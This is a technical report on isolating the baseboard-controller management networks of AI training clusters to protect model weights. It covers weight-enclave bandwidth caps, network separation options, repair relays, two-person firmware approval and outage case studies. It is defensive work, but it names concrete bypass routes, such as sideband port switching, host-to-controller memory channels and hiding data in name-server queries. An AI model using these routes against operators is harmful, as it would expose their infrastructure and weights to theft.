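The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but this does not mean that either company has adopted it.

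All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network can join several sites, but traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. All the network's equipment and the desks from which people use it must be in physically hardened areas.

Within this network, the servers that directly handle weights sit in weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies one site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so researchers cannot write and try out code there. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped", but code can enter an enclave and model outputs can leave it over a controlled connection, so under the strict definition only the outer network has an air gap.

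At the enclave's boundary, hardware limits how fast data can leave. The cap should make copying a model impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure, but the arithmetic is simple: divide the size of the model by the time a theft should take. For the 1-terabyte model used earlier, and a target of one year:

8 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

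That allows about 2.7 gigabytes a day. If a token takes four bytes, the enclave could send roughly 8,000 tokens per second. This would be far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users, but it might suit a company that uses the model for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning text before its answers leave the enclave.

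The one-year figure applies only if the thief needs a full-quality copy. If half a byte per parameter were good enough, the same cap would delay the theft by only six months, so the operator should calculate from the smallest copy worth stealing. The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because any data above the limit has to be moved on encrypted drives. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate limits, but only as an option for the gateways of some high-security data centres.

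Each accelerator in an enclave must have its own root of trust, with an identity built in at the factory. It must reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the host, and it must be able to block the host from memory that holds weights. An intruder who moved from a BMC to the host would then still lack access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial accelerators do not fully meet these requirements.

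### What the SL5 Standard leaves open about management ports

The SL5 Standard does not mention BMCs or management ports. The omission may be temporary, since version 0.1 covers only preparations that take a long time and many other controls are expected to be added. But separate management cables and switches are also easier to plan before a building is finished.

Some of its general rules do restrict management networks. A ban on outside connections means that administrators cannot reach a BMC from home. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a hardened area, and this rule should cover the management servers. A cap on data leaving an enclave should, on a natural reading, apply to every cable that leaves it.

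An engineer could still read the cap as applying only to the production network. A single management network serving both the weight enclave and the rest of the site would connect the two sides of the boundary without passing through the device that enforces the cap. Copying the 1-terabyte model through one management port at full speed would take 2.2 hours instead of a year. Any company that adopts the standard should close this gap in its own requirements.

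### The case for treating management as the most privileged tier

The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Its main finding, published in February 2026, is that they were not designed for AI training. One gap it identifies is the management plane, its term for BMCs and the software that schedules jobs and manages firmware and networks. A break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

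The foundation recommends classing this layer as Tier 0, a label that security teams use for systems that control all the others, such as the servers that check every login. An operator would then protect a BMC as carefully as the company's master passwords. The foundation advises operators to harden access paths to BMCs, isolate management networks, monitor them where possible and vet firmware suppliers.

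The argument for the ranking is strong, since anything less than the top tier would put the controller below the machines it controls.

SP 800-234 has rules for a management zone, so the claim that existing standards miss the management plane is too broad. The foundation itself considers those standards effective for the environments they were written for. However, the general standards lack a specific requirement for BMCs, which NVIDIA's SEC12 sets out in two sentences.

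The foundation also recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. SP 800-234 instead starts from the moderate baseline so that the overlay suits a wide range of supercomputers, and operators can add to it. The foundation's starting point is more suitable for a site that holds valuable unpublished weights.

### Who checks

None of these documents provides a dedicated third-party test of management isolation. NVIDIA requires a SOC 2 report of type 1 or better. SOC 2 is a general audit of a service company's controls, and a type 1 report covers their design at one point in time. Whether the auditor looks at BMCs depends on which controls the company puts in scope. A customer should therefore also ask to see the SEC12 test results.

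The SL5 Standard relies on self-certification by the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The doubt is well founded, because a certificate will not deter an attacker with $1 billion.

Voluntary guidance can later become legally binding. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53, and expects that a final SP 800-239 could enter procurement rules or contracts in the same way. A company hoping to sell computing to the US government therefore has some reason to follow the draft now, although the current version contains little on management networks for it to comply with.

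### A requirement for a university cluster

Suppose a university runs 200 GPU servers for several hundred researchers, who publish most of their models. The likely attackers are criminals looking for easy targets and people who have stolen a student's password. They belong to RAND's second level and the lower end of the third. The university could lose weeks of computing time in a break-in, but it has few secret model weights to steal.

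SP 800-234 is a sensible base, with SEC12 and SEC22 to make it specific:

- The management ports of all servers, switches and power units go on a VLAN of their own. There is no route to it from the login servers, from users' jobs or from the campus network.
- Administrators enter through a bastion and log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.
- Every server has TPM 2.0 and secure boot switched on.
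- The bastion's logs go to another machine, which keeps them for at least 30 days, the minimum that NVIDIA sets for audit logs.

The university can check the first rule by trying to reach the BMCs from a login server, an ordinary job and an office computer. All three attempts should fail, and staff should repeat them whenever someone changes the switch settings.

An attacker who found a flaw in the shared switches could still cross between the networks, and nobody would notice altered BMC firmware. For this site, I doubt removing those risks is the best use of a limited budget.

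The calculation changes if the university starts hosting a company's unpublished model, which more capable attackers would want, or renting out whole servers, which gives users full control of a host.

### A requirement for a frontier training site

Now suppose a company trains models that it will not publish and expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal them. It needs protection at level 4 today and level 5 within a few years. NVIDIA's rules are too weak for this, and the SL5 Standard does not cover management ports, so the company has to combine the two and add to them:

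- Each weight enclave has its own management network, with separate switches and cables that end inside the enclave. The bastion and the management servers stand in the same hardened area.
- Any management data that leaves the enclave passes through the same hardware cap as everything else.
- Every component with replaceable firmware has a hardware root of trust, including the BMC, and must pass attestation before the server receives any work.
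- Purchase contracts list these features, and staff test a sample of the hardware on delivery.

The second rule affects daily operations. If each BMC in the 18,432 compute trays of NVIDIA's largest cloud layout sends one kilobyte of readings per minute, together they produce about 2.5 million bits per second, roughly ten times the one-year cap calculated above. The monitoring system therefore has to run inside the enclave and send out only summaries and alarms. Administrators have to work on site or from another hardened office on the same closed network.

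The company cannot buy all of this yet. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add these features after manufacture. Until then, the company can build the separate management network, which needs no new chips, and require attestation from the components that already support it.

The company should not rely on its own security officer's signature as proof. SP 800-53 already includes a control for testing whether data can be smuggled out. An outside team could run such a test by placing a dummy file the size of the model on a server in the enclave and trying to get it out, starting one attempt from a BMC.

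## Designing a separate management network

A management network that covers only the BMCs of GPU servers can leave out most of a cluster's management ports. A cluster of 1,152 GPUs, for example, can have about 1,500 of these ports, and only 288 belong to the GPU servers' BMCs. The rest are on network cards, switches, power shelves, cooling equipment and supporting servers.

### Listing the ports

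The network company Cisco (2026) gives an unusually full list in *Cisco N9000 Cloud RA with NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a design for cloud providers. A GB300 NVL72 is an NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Cisco's out-of-band network connects:

- Compute trays and NVLink switch trays, which have BMC ports and host management ports. A host management port leads to the machine's operating system, not to its BMC.
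- BlueField-3 network cards, one per compute tray, each with a BMC of its own.
- Power shelves and power distribution units.
- The coolant distribution unit in the rack, and the gateways that control the flow valves.
- Storage servers and management servers, again with a BMC port and a host port each.
- Terminal servers, another name for serial console servers.
- The management ports of the network switches, unless the operator puts them on yet another network.

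The less obvious entries can do a lot of damage if compromised. In NVIDIA's GB300 design, all network traffic to the host passes through software on the BlueField card, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. An attacker who took over the card through its BMC could probably control the server's production connection without touching the server's own BMC.

The power shelves are another example. Each rack has eight 33-kilowatt shelves and draws up to 142 kilowatts. Switching off four of them leaves 132 kilowatts, which is too little for a rack at full load.

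The cooling equipment also matters for safety. Cisco's out-of-band network forwards leak alarms to the building management system, which runs the site's power and cooling, so that it can close valves and cut power in time. An intruder who suppressed those alarms could let a leak cause permanent damage.

A list taken from the drawings will probably be wrong somewhere. Moore (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* that network maps show the intended state and almost never the real one, even when software generates them from the devices' own settings. Staff should trace the cables in one finished rack, then compare the list with the hardware addresses that the management switches have recorded.

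### The options, from a shared port to no connection

In the cheapest option, the BMC has no network port of its own. Instead, the BMC shares the host's port through an internal link to the host's network card, called a sideband (the usual standard is NC-SI). The card uses each packet's hardware address and VLAN to direct it to the host or the BMC. As Moore points out, the host and BMC then share one switch port and one set of access rules, which were written for the server.

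With a VLAN, the BMC has its own port and cable, but the switch at the other end also serves the production network.

A routed overlay keeps management traffic separate across many racks. The first switch wraps each management packet in a second packet with a VXLAN label, the switches in the middle forward the outer packet, and the last switch unwraps it. The management network also has its own routing table (a VRF), so a production server has no route to a BMC unless someone adds one.

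The remaining options are separate switches and cables, and no connection at all, which means leaving the management port unplugged.

| Option | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Port shared with the host | Nothing by itself | Anyone who can send packets to the server's part of the production network |
| VLAN on shared switches | Users and intruders on production servers | Configuration mistakes, takeover of a shared switch, outage of a shared switch |
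| Routed overlay (VXLAN and VRF) | The same, across many racks | The same, and routes that someone announces too widely |
| Own switches and cables | Also takeovers and outages of production switches | Machines connected to both networks, stolen administrator passwords, channels inside the server |
| No connection | Anyone who would come over the management network | An intruder on the host, who can still reach the BMC from inside |

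Mistakes are a bigger worry with shared switches than the table suggests. Moore notes that overlapping VLANs can go unnoticed for years. With physically separate networks, somebody can still plug a cable into the wrong one, but a technician can find that mistake by looking, particularly if management cables have their own colour.

Outages are the other reason not to share the production network. If its switches fail, administrators who reach the BMCs through a VLAN or an overlay lose access to them when they need it more than usual. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) therefore says that management traffic should never pass through the devices being managed. It also discourages carrying management traffic between sites over virtual private networks, because they add complexity and security risk.

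A management network with its own switches still needs access rules. In the physical design that the NSA recommends, each device's management interface has a strict list of permitted addresses, in case somebody misconfigures the network around it. Administrators' workstations connect only to the management network.

Leaving ports unplugged is impractical for a whole cluster, because somebody would have to walk to the rack for every failure. But it works well for individual ports that nobody uses.

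A university that mostly fears opportunistic criminals can reasonably rely on a VLAN alone. A company that rents out whole servers or holds valuable model weights should have separate switches. The racks in a GPU cluster already contain most of these switches, so this adds relatively little equipment.

### What NVIDIA and Cisco actually publish

NVIDIA's B300 SuperPOD, built from eight-GPU servers, carries management traffic over a routed overlay. Small switches collect traffic from the management ports and send it through the same spine (the layer of large switches that connects all the others) as in-band traffic. NVIDIA says the two share "a common physical network", with VXLAN keeping them separate.

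Like the GB200 and Rubin designs, this design announces its out-of-band routes to the customer's network. The customer can discard those routes on every router except the one in front of the bastion. This is also the simplest way to meet NVIDIA's rule SEC12.

Above its lowest level, the GB200 SuperPOD's out-of-band network shares switches with storage and in-band traffic, and only a VXLAN separates it from that traffic. NVIDIA nevertheless lists it as one of four physical fabrics, alongside the storage and in-band fabric.

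In this design, NVIDIA also announces routes to the building management system, so the customer has to filter those too. The GB200 and B300 designs differ more in how NVIDIA describes them than in how much they separate management traffic.

The newer Rubin NVL8 design comes closer to real separation because it adds a pair of spine switches for the out-of-band network, and NVIDIA asks customers to provide a dedicated uplink for that network. But NVIDIA presents the pair as an extension of the Ethernet fabric and still relies on "logical network separation" to secure the ports. A buyer should ask whether any cable connects these switches to the fabric's other spine switches.

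Cisco's cloud design gives the out-of-band network its own switches at both levels, and tenants have no access to that network. Of the five designs compared here, Cisco's is the only one that clearly keeps the networks physically separate above the rack.

On the same day in August 2026, Cisco updated a second design for the same NVIDIA racks, *Cisco N9000 Enterprise RA* (Cisco, 2026), this one for companies' own data centres. It again counts the out-of-band network as one of three "separate fabrics", but the uplinks from the racks' management switches connect to the spine of the converged network, which also carries storage and customer traffic. With 16 racks, 64 links of 100 gigabits per second connect the two fabrics.

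This arrangement contradicts Cisco's own best practices. A configuration error that took down the converged spine would also cut administrators off from the BMCs in every rack. Cisco does not explain why the two designs differ, but a cloud provider would have good reason to choose the stricter one because outside customers use its servers.

### Paths around a separate cable

Connecting a dedicated management cable does not remove the sideband. Many BMCs support both a dedicated port and the sideband, and one command switches between them. On Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers the command requires administrator rights, but on Huawei servers an operator account is enough, according to Moore. A reset can also cause the switch accidentally, as Kerner describes for servers with a shared port.

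The most reliable fix is to buy boards without the sideband. Otherwise, staff should check the setting after every reset and firmware update. They can also configure each production switch port to accept only the host's hardware address, which blocks a BMC using its own address. This prevents accidental connections, but an intruder who controls the BMC might be able to copy the host's address.

The channels between a host and its own BMC are harder to close because they are inside the server. OpenBMC treats every request on one of these channels as an administrator's. Two older generations of a common BMC chip, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, also let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. Researchers published this flaw in January 2019, and affected chips continued to ship for years.

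Firmware can switch off these memory channels. OpenBMC also has a filter that permits only listed commands from the host, but the operator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the operator lower the host's privilege level.

Blocking the relevant drivers in the host's operating system helps when users have ordinary accounts, but a customer with administrator rights can load them again, so on rented servers the operator has to set the restriction in the BMC or the boot firmware. Some monitoring programs on the host read temperatures through these channels, so the operator will have to collect those readings over the out-of-band network instead.

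Servers connected to both networks are the most common bridge between them, and Cisco's cloud design has many. The 1,152-GPU version has 28 management servers, each with fast links to the converged network and two ports on the out-of-band management network. Storage servers also have a host port on the management network. The compute trays apparently do too, which would give the operating system of every GPU server a physical connection to that network.

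The host ports should be on their own VLAN with no route to the BMCs, or stay unplugged if in-band management makes them unnecessary. The NSA recommends at least two dedicated management machines that only authorised administrators can use. It also recommends separate login and logging servers for the management network, so that an intruder cannot cross between networks through a shared server.

The cluster manager is hard to isolate because it needs both networks. It installs operating systems over the production network and switches servers on and off through their BMCs. NVIDIA's GB200 design gives it a dedicated network segment for reaching out-of-band devices. An operator can also place a small relay between the cluster manager and the BMCs that forwards only requests to restart a server or read its sensors. Firmware updates and account changes would then have to come from a machine with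 no production connection.

A similar filter belongs between the management network and the building management system. It should pass leak alarms, sensor readings and the few valve and power commands the site needs.

The last path an intruder can take is from one BMC to another. If 288 BMCs share a segment, an intruder on one can attack the other 287 directly, and NVIDIA's security researchers warn that a single compromised BMC can give persistent access to a whole fleet. BMCs rarely need to communicate with each other, so the switch can block all traffic between them and let them communicate only with the management servers.

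For critical devices such as outer firewalls, the NSA suggests using the serial console instead. The console connection cannot carry ordinary network traffic, so an attacker who has taken over a device cannot reach its neighbours through the console.

### runZero's controls, in order

Moore ended his 2026 talk with six measures for operators, in order of priority:

1. Disable IPMI where the platform allows it, and limit which addresses can reach Redfish.
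2. Disable the host's internal channel to the BMC, and block the drivers for it.
3. Give every device a unique username as well as a unique password.
4. Use only Redfish, with IPMI off.
5. Put each device on its own VLAN where the topology allows it.
6. Use a dedicated management port, and avoid the sideband.

The first and fourth measures largely repeat each other, which shows how much of the trouble Moore attributes to IPMI. The unusual advice in the third is useful because some controllers refuse to send the password-derived code for a username that does not exist, so an attacker who cannot guess the username gets no code to crack.

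Before disabling IPMI, an operator should confirm that the cluster manager can do everything it needs through Redfish, because NVIDIA's reference designs describe the out-of-band network as carrying all IPMI control traffic. Redfish's web services also have faults. Those that Moore's team found ranged from some that required an administrator's account to one that required no login.

This order suits a fleet that is already running, where changing a setting is much easier than changing a cable. For a new cluster, the last two measures should come first, because the board's designer decides whether a sideband exists and the network design determines how easily the operator can isolate each device. The other measures can wait until the servers arrive.

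A 1,152-GPU cluster can give each device its own VLAN, because its racks have about 1,300 management ports and a switch can distinguish 4,094 VLANs. In larger clusters, routing between racks allows each rack to reuse the same VLAN numbers. Blocking traffic between ports on a single VLAN provides much the same isolation with less administration.

### Could logins and encryption replace separation?

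An operator who fully applied the zero-trust approach that Guo and Tomlinson recommend would not need a separate management network. If a BMC accepts only encrypted requests from machines with a valid certificate, it shouldn't matter who else can send it packets. The operator would need fewer switches and cables, and would no longer depend on a network map that is probably out of date.

A separate network does not protect against an administrator who turns malicious, and BMCs that trust everything on their own segment make an intruder's work easier. Even so, Guo and Tomlinson do not abandon separation.

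A BMC has to process a request before it can reject it, and attackers can exploit some flaws at that stage. Moore found such a flaw in the remote-login service of HPE's iLO 4. It takes effect before the two sides have agreed on an encryption key, and it exposed the controller's factory password. A network that kept the attacker's packets from reaching the controller would have prevented this, which no password policy or certificate could have done.

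BMC firmware has also implemented encryption and certificates insecurely. In firmware from three vendors, the BMC negotiated encryption and integrity checks at login but then accepted commands that used neither. AMI's public firmware contained the private key for its certificate-based Redfish login, so anyone with a copy could issue certificates that the BMC would accept.

A gateway in front of the BMCs can verify each request before passing it on, and a defender of zero trust could argue that better software of this kind should do the checking. This is a sensible design, and the relay described above is a simple version of it. But the gateway protects a BMC only if nobody can reach the BMC except through it, and ensuring that means separating the network.

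Operators can also restrict the network on the day a new flaw appears. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises those waiting for patches to limit management access to trusted addresses or a dedicated network. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* passes on similar advice from Eclypsium about the earlier Redfish flaw.

An AI cluster should therefore have both a separate management network and individual logins. The separate network limits who can attempt an attack on a BMC, and the logins limit what someone can do after getting onto that network. If the operator can't afford both at once, the separate network should come first, because the operator can build it without waiting for BMC makers to fix their code.

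### Sizing the network for 1,152 GPUs

Sixteen GB300 NVL72 racks hold 1,152 GPUs. The count below uses the numbers of trays and shelves from NVIDIA and the types of port from Cisco. It assumes one port of each type per device and one cooling unit per rack.

| Ports in one rack | Number |
|---|---|
| BMCs of compute trays | 18 |
| Host management ports of compute trays | 18 |
| BMCs of BlueField-3 cards | 18 |
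| BMCs of NVLink switch trays | 9 |
| Host management ports of NVLink switch trays | 9 |
| Power shelves | 8 |
| Coolant distribution unit | 1 |
| Total | 81 |

Each rack has two SN2201 management switches, which have 48 ports each according to NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware*. The rack's 81 cables leave 15 of the 96 ports free. Sixteen racks have 32 switches, with 1,296 of 1,536 ports in use.

The second switch in each rack provides capacity, not backup. Even without the host management ports, a rack needs 54 ports, which is more than one switch has. If a switch fails, everything plugged into it becomes unreachable. It would make sense to connect each tray's BMC to one switch and its BlueField card to the other, and to split the power shelves evenly, so that administrators don't lose visibility of a whole rack when one switch fails.

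Outside the GPU racks, Cisco's designs imply at least 220 more ports:

- 28 management servers with two ports each need 56.
- 32 storage servers, the maximum in the enterprise design at this size, need 64.
- 100 production switches need one each. Of these, 82 connect the GPUs and 18 form the converged network.

Three of the 96-port switches in Cisco's cloud design provide 288 ports. That leaves 68 ports for power distribution units, valve gateways and terminal servers, whose numbers depend on the building.

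The next layer has to join all these switches. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* suggests a spine of 25 or 100 gigabits per second above the SN2201 switches. Cisco's cloud design has a 36-port, 100-gigabit switch that suits this role. With one uplink from each in-rack switch, two of these aggregation switches would take 16 rack uplinks each. The three 96-port switches would connect to both, so each aggregation switch would use 19 of its 36 ports. Sixteen racks don't need the further spine layer in Cisco's design.

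If each in-rack switch has only one uplink, the failure of one aggregation switch would disconnect half of them. Giving each a second uplink would fix this but would fill 35 of the 36 ports, leaving one for the firewalls and none to link the two aggregation switches. The operator would then need four aggregation switches, or two larger ones.

The separate network therefore requires five to seven switches beyond those in the racks. A design that shares the production spine would still need the three 96-port switches to connect the cables, and it would occupy 32 to 64 ports on the spine. Separation thus adds two to four aggregation switches to a cluster that already has 132 switches. The NSA's warning that physical separation is expensive applies mainly to sites that start without management switches.

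The operator also needs two firewalls, so that one can fail or restart without locking everyone out. Each should connect to the aggregation switches and have separate interfaces for the bastion, the cluster manager and the building management system. A design with shared switches would need these firewalls too.

The firewalls don't need to be fast. If the firmware for each compute tray takes up 1 gigabyte, sending it separately to all 288 trays means moving 2,304 gigabits, which takes about 4 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 38 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the update server is inside the management network, staff need to bring in only one copy, and the firewalls otherwise carry little more than commands, console text and sensor readings.

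The operator could then limit outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take at least 22 hours, however many management ports the thief used at once.

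## Running an isolated management network

In daily operation, hardware failures strain an isolated management network more than anything else does. In a large cluster, software handles most of the response, largely through the BMCs. Like the cluster manager, the server that runs this software needs access to both networks, so it connects them.

### The repair server as a bridge

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes on average, or 80 to 96 a day, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google's repair system. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. If failures grow in proportion to size, that would be one every 23 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which roughly agrees with the *HardwareDx* figure. At these rates, the 1,152-GPU cluster from the previous section would have a failure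 every 22 to 34 hours.

An operator could avoid the bridge by having people do every repair through the bastion, but this would be slow. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system on newly introduced accelerators, reports that automation cut the average time to return a faulty server to service from 55.5 hours to 5 hours over six months. At Google's failure rate, NVIDIA's largest cloud layout would have about 65 failures a day. About 150 of its 18,432 compute trays would be out of service at any time if repairs took 55.5 hours, compared with about 14 if they took 5 hours.

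Much of the automation doesn't need to send commands, though. Google's system reads test results, sensor readings and logs, identifies the faulty component and prescribes a repair for a technician to carry out. Wen and colleagues report that it runs in more than 50 clusters and has cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. If the system fails, hand-written rules take over, and experts handle machines that still fail after several attempts.

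An operator can use the same division to restrict the bridge. The diagnosis software stays on the production side and works from exported readings. To restart a server, it sends a request to the small relay described in the previous section, and only the relay can reach the BMCs.

The relay needs a short list of permitted commands. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* gives a starting point, because it lists the Redfish operations that NVIDIA's Infra Controller uses. This is the management system in which NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in September 2026. A reasonable set of rules would be:

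| Operation | Repair software | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensors, event logs and firmware versions | Yes | Yes |
| Restart or power-cycle | Only servers that the job scheduler has taken out of service, a few per hour | Yes |
| Change the boot order | Only between the local disk and the site's installation server | Yes |
| Open the text console | No | Through the bastion |
| Update firmware | No | Two people |
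| Change secure boot or BMC accounts | No | Two people |

The Infra Controller can update firmware and turn off secure boot, so it belongs inside the management network, behind the relay. The BMCs' user roles are too coarse to replace these rules, since a BMC cannot detect whether a server is running a job.

With about one failure a day, an hourly limit of five power cycles would hardly ever delay a repair, but an intruder would need 58 hours to switch off all 288 compute trays. One power cut is enough to stop a training run, so the relay should also check with the scheduler. When a real fault takes down a whole rack, an administrator can lift the limit.

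Preventing mistakes is as good a reason for the limit as stopping intruders. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30% of cascading failures.

Repair software also takes some of its evidence from the machine it is repairing, so a customer with administrator rights could write false errors into the host's log to provoke a repair. NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as the first design principle of the Infra Controller. Under the rules above, false errors could at worst get that customer's own server restarted or reinstalled.

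A second bridge may connect the management network to the outside. The Infra Controller includes an agent that keeps a connection open to a control service in the cloud and takes commands from it. Someone who took over the cloud service could presumably send commands to the site. NVIDIA supports running the system without its online software catalogue. A site that holds secret weights should choose this mode and check that the agent's outside connection is gone.

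### Short-lived credentials and two-person approval

A BMC password normally works until somebody changes it, so the repair software should never have one. The software can identify itself to the relay with a certificate that expires after an hour, while the relay stores the BMC passwords and uses them on the software's behalf. A thief who copied the certificate could send only the few commands that the relay allows, and for no more than an hour.

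It is better for the relay to use a separate password for each BMC. The Infra Controller replaces each BMC's factory password when it takes over a server, but in NVIDIA's setup guide, the operator chooses one password for all host BMCs, so anyone who learned it could log in to every server. NVIDIA's *Create Or Update BMC Credential* allows the operator to set a different password for each one.

According to NVIDIA, version 2.1 can also change BMC passwords automatically, but only while nobody is using the machine. During a long training run, most of the servers not in use are out for repair. At one repair a day, changing the passwords on 288 servers this way would take at least 288 days, so the operator should also change all the passwords between runs.

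Firmware changes need a stricter rule because one bad file can disable or compromise every BMC of the same model. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre. Their example is releasing a model, but a firmware update to thousands of controllers is surely critical too.

With two-person approval, one engineer submits the hash of the firmware file, a list of servers and a time window. Another engineer compares the hash with the manufacturer's and approves the request with their own security key. The update server installs firmware only if two different people have signed the same hash, and the approval expires when the window closes. This protects against one stolen account or one malicious administrator, but not if the reviewer approves requests without checking them.

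The rule also offers no protection if either engineer can edit it. In NVIDIA Mission Control's hardware-recovery tool, the default roles let new users perform any action and change any repair script. Operators can change this default and set permissions for each script, and they should do both before creating the first ordinary account.

### How administrators get in

A visit through the bastion could go like this:

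1. The engineer files a request that names the devices and the reason. A colleague approves it for a fixed period, such as four hours.
2. The engineer connects to a virtual private network (VPN) from a company laptop, with a second factor. Cisco advises sending all of the laptop's traffic through the company's security checks while it is connected, and preventing VPN users from reaching each other's machines.
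3. The engineer logs in to the bastion with an account that exists only there.
4. The bastion connects to the named device and fills in the password, which the engineer never sees. It records the session, including commands and file transfers.
5. When the period ends, the bastion closes the session and the relay changes the device's password.

Cisco also recommends connecting VPN logins to the company's central user directory, which makes it easier to remove people who leave. An operator can do this and still follow the NSA's advice to give the management network its own login server, by using the central directory for the VPN and a separate one for the bastion. An intruder who controlled the company directory could then get through the VPN but would still need a separate login for the bastion.

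Equipment makers' support staff should use the same route, with an employee watching and access that expires automatically. Approval has to be quick, day or night, because if it takes hours, somebody will eventually install a modem to bypass the approved route.

Customers who rent servers don't need to enter the management network. The Infra Controller's console service checks that a user is currently renting a machine before showing them its console. NVIDIA's *Rebooting a machine* directs customers to a restart request that covers only their own rented server, and reserves direct power control for the provider's administrators.

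The site also needs an emergency account that works when the login server is down. Staff can keep its password in a sealed envelope in a safe, and any use of the account should set off an alarm.

### Bringing in firmware

An isolated network cannot download its own updates, so staff have to carry firmware across the boundary without carrying anything else:

1. **Download.** A machine with internet access, but no connection to the management network, fetches the file and its signature from the maker.
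2. **Verify.** Staff check the signature with a key they already had and compare the hash with one from another channel, such as a security bulletin. An attacker who replaced the file on a download page could have replaced the hash beside it as well.
3. **Scan.** Virus scanners recognise little in BMC firmware. It is more useful to unpack the file, list what has changed since the last version, and look for built-in passwords and outdated components. Moore's team used language models for similar work, and an operator could do the same.
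4. **Transfer.** Staff write the file to a blank disc that accepts data only once, and carry it to the update server. The server calculates the hash again, and this is the hash that the two approvers sign.
5. **Stage.** The update goes to a spare server of each model, then to one rack, and then to the rest in groups.

Version 2.1 of the Infra Controller can stage an update by limiting each phase to a set share of the racks. The controller can also store a checksum with each firmware file. NVIDIA makes this optional, but the operator should require it.

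A sensible pace for 16 racks would be to update one on the first day, four on the second and eleven on the third. If the new firmware stops BMCs from restarting, the first day's loss is at most 18 compute trays. An urgent security fix may justify shorter waits, but not skipping the hash check, which takes seconds.

Staging catches faulty updates much better than malicious ones, because an implant can behave normally for months. Operators still need to use attestation to confirm what each component runs after the update.

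### Sending logs out

Security staff need logs from the management network, stored where an intruder on that network cannot delete them. The logs should include bastion sessions, requests that the relay refused, BMC events and blocked connections. An internal server collects them and passes copies to the company's monitoring system.

Most sites need only a firewall rule that lets this one server open connections to one outside address. A site that expects stronger attackers can use a one-way link, often called a data diode. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the inner end and only a receiver at the outer end, so nobody can send a command back through it, even if the monitoring system is compromised.

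The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived or ask for it again. The sender therefore numbers its messages, sends each one more than once and keeps its own copy for a few weeks. It should also send a short signal every minute, so that staff notice if the link breaks or somebody switches off the logging.

A one-way link that sends readings out can also carry stolen data out, so the operator has to limit its speed as well. If 1,500 devices each send one kilobyte of readings per minute, they produce 200,000 bits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second leaves plenty of room for bursts, and at that rate a 1-terabyte model would take 93 days to copy.

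### Time, names and certificates

Devices on the management network need the correct time to check certificates and to put events in order. They also need a way to look up addresses by name. Ordinary networks usually get both from outside, but the operator of an isolated network has to supply them inside it.

Two internal servers with satellite receivers are enough to provide time. The Infra Controller configures which time server and name server devices use, but NVIDIA lists the time server as an external system that the operator must provide. If the operator enters the company's usual time server, the management network becomes dependent on production.

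The internal name server should answer only for devices on the management network. Many name servers forward queries to the internet when they can't answer them. Forwarding should be turned off, because an intruder can hide data in those queries.

Certificates should come from an internal authority, and somebody has to watch the expiry dates. In version 2.1 of the Infra Controller, the software that renews certificates on NVLink switches cannot replace one that has already expired, because it must first inspect the certificate over a secure connection, which NVIDIA says the expired certificate prevents. An alarm 30 days before expiry would avoid the problem, and a serial console lets administrators reach the switch if they miss the alarm.

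All these services must be able to start while production is down. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* specifies at least three servers in the data centre for the Infra Controller, so that one can fail. But none of them can start during a production outage if they all need a login server, a disk or a name lookup on the production network.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a routine command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it run (Facebook, 2021).

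The company's name servers were still working, but they were programmed to take themselves off the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. Nobody could then look up Facebook's addresses, and many internal tools for fixing outages stopped working too.

The out-of-band network was also down. Facebook does not explain why, so the case shows that recovery access can fail together with production, but not which shared part caused this. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Facebook's parent company, Meta.

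Facebook considers the slower recovery worth accepting for better everyday security. This argument is even stronger for a company with secret model weights, because it can restart a training run from a saved copy but cannot take back a stolen model. However, the argument only justifies locked doors and hardened routers. It doesn't justify an out-of-band network that fails along with production, because such a network doesn't make anything more secure.

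### Rogers, July 2022

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a longer outage with a clearer cause. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, staff deleted a filter from some of its routers. The resulting flood of routing data overloaded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they accepted, and they began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call the emergency services. Rogers restored service gradually until 7:00 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the outage began.

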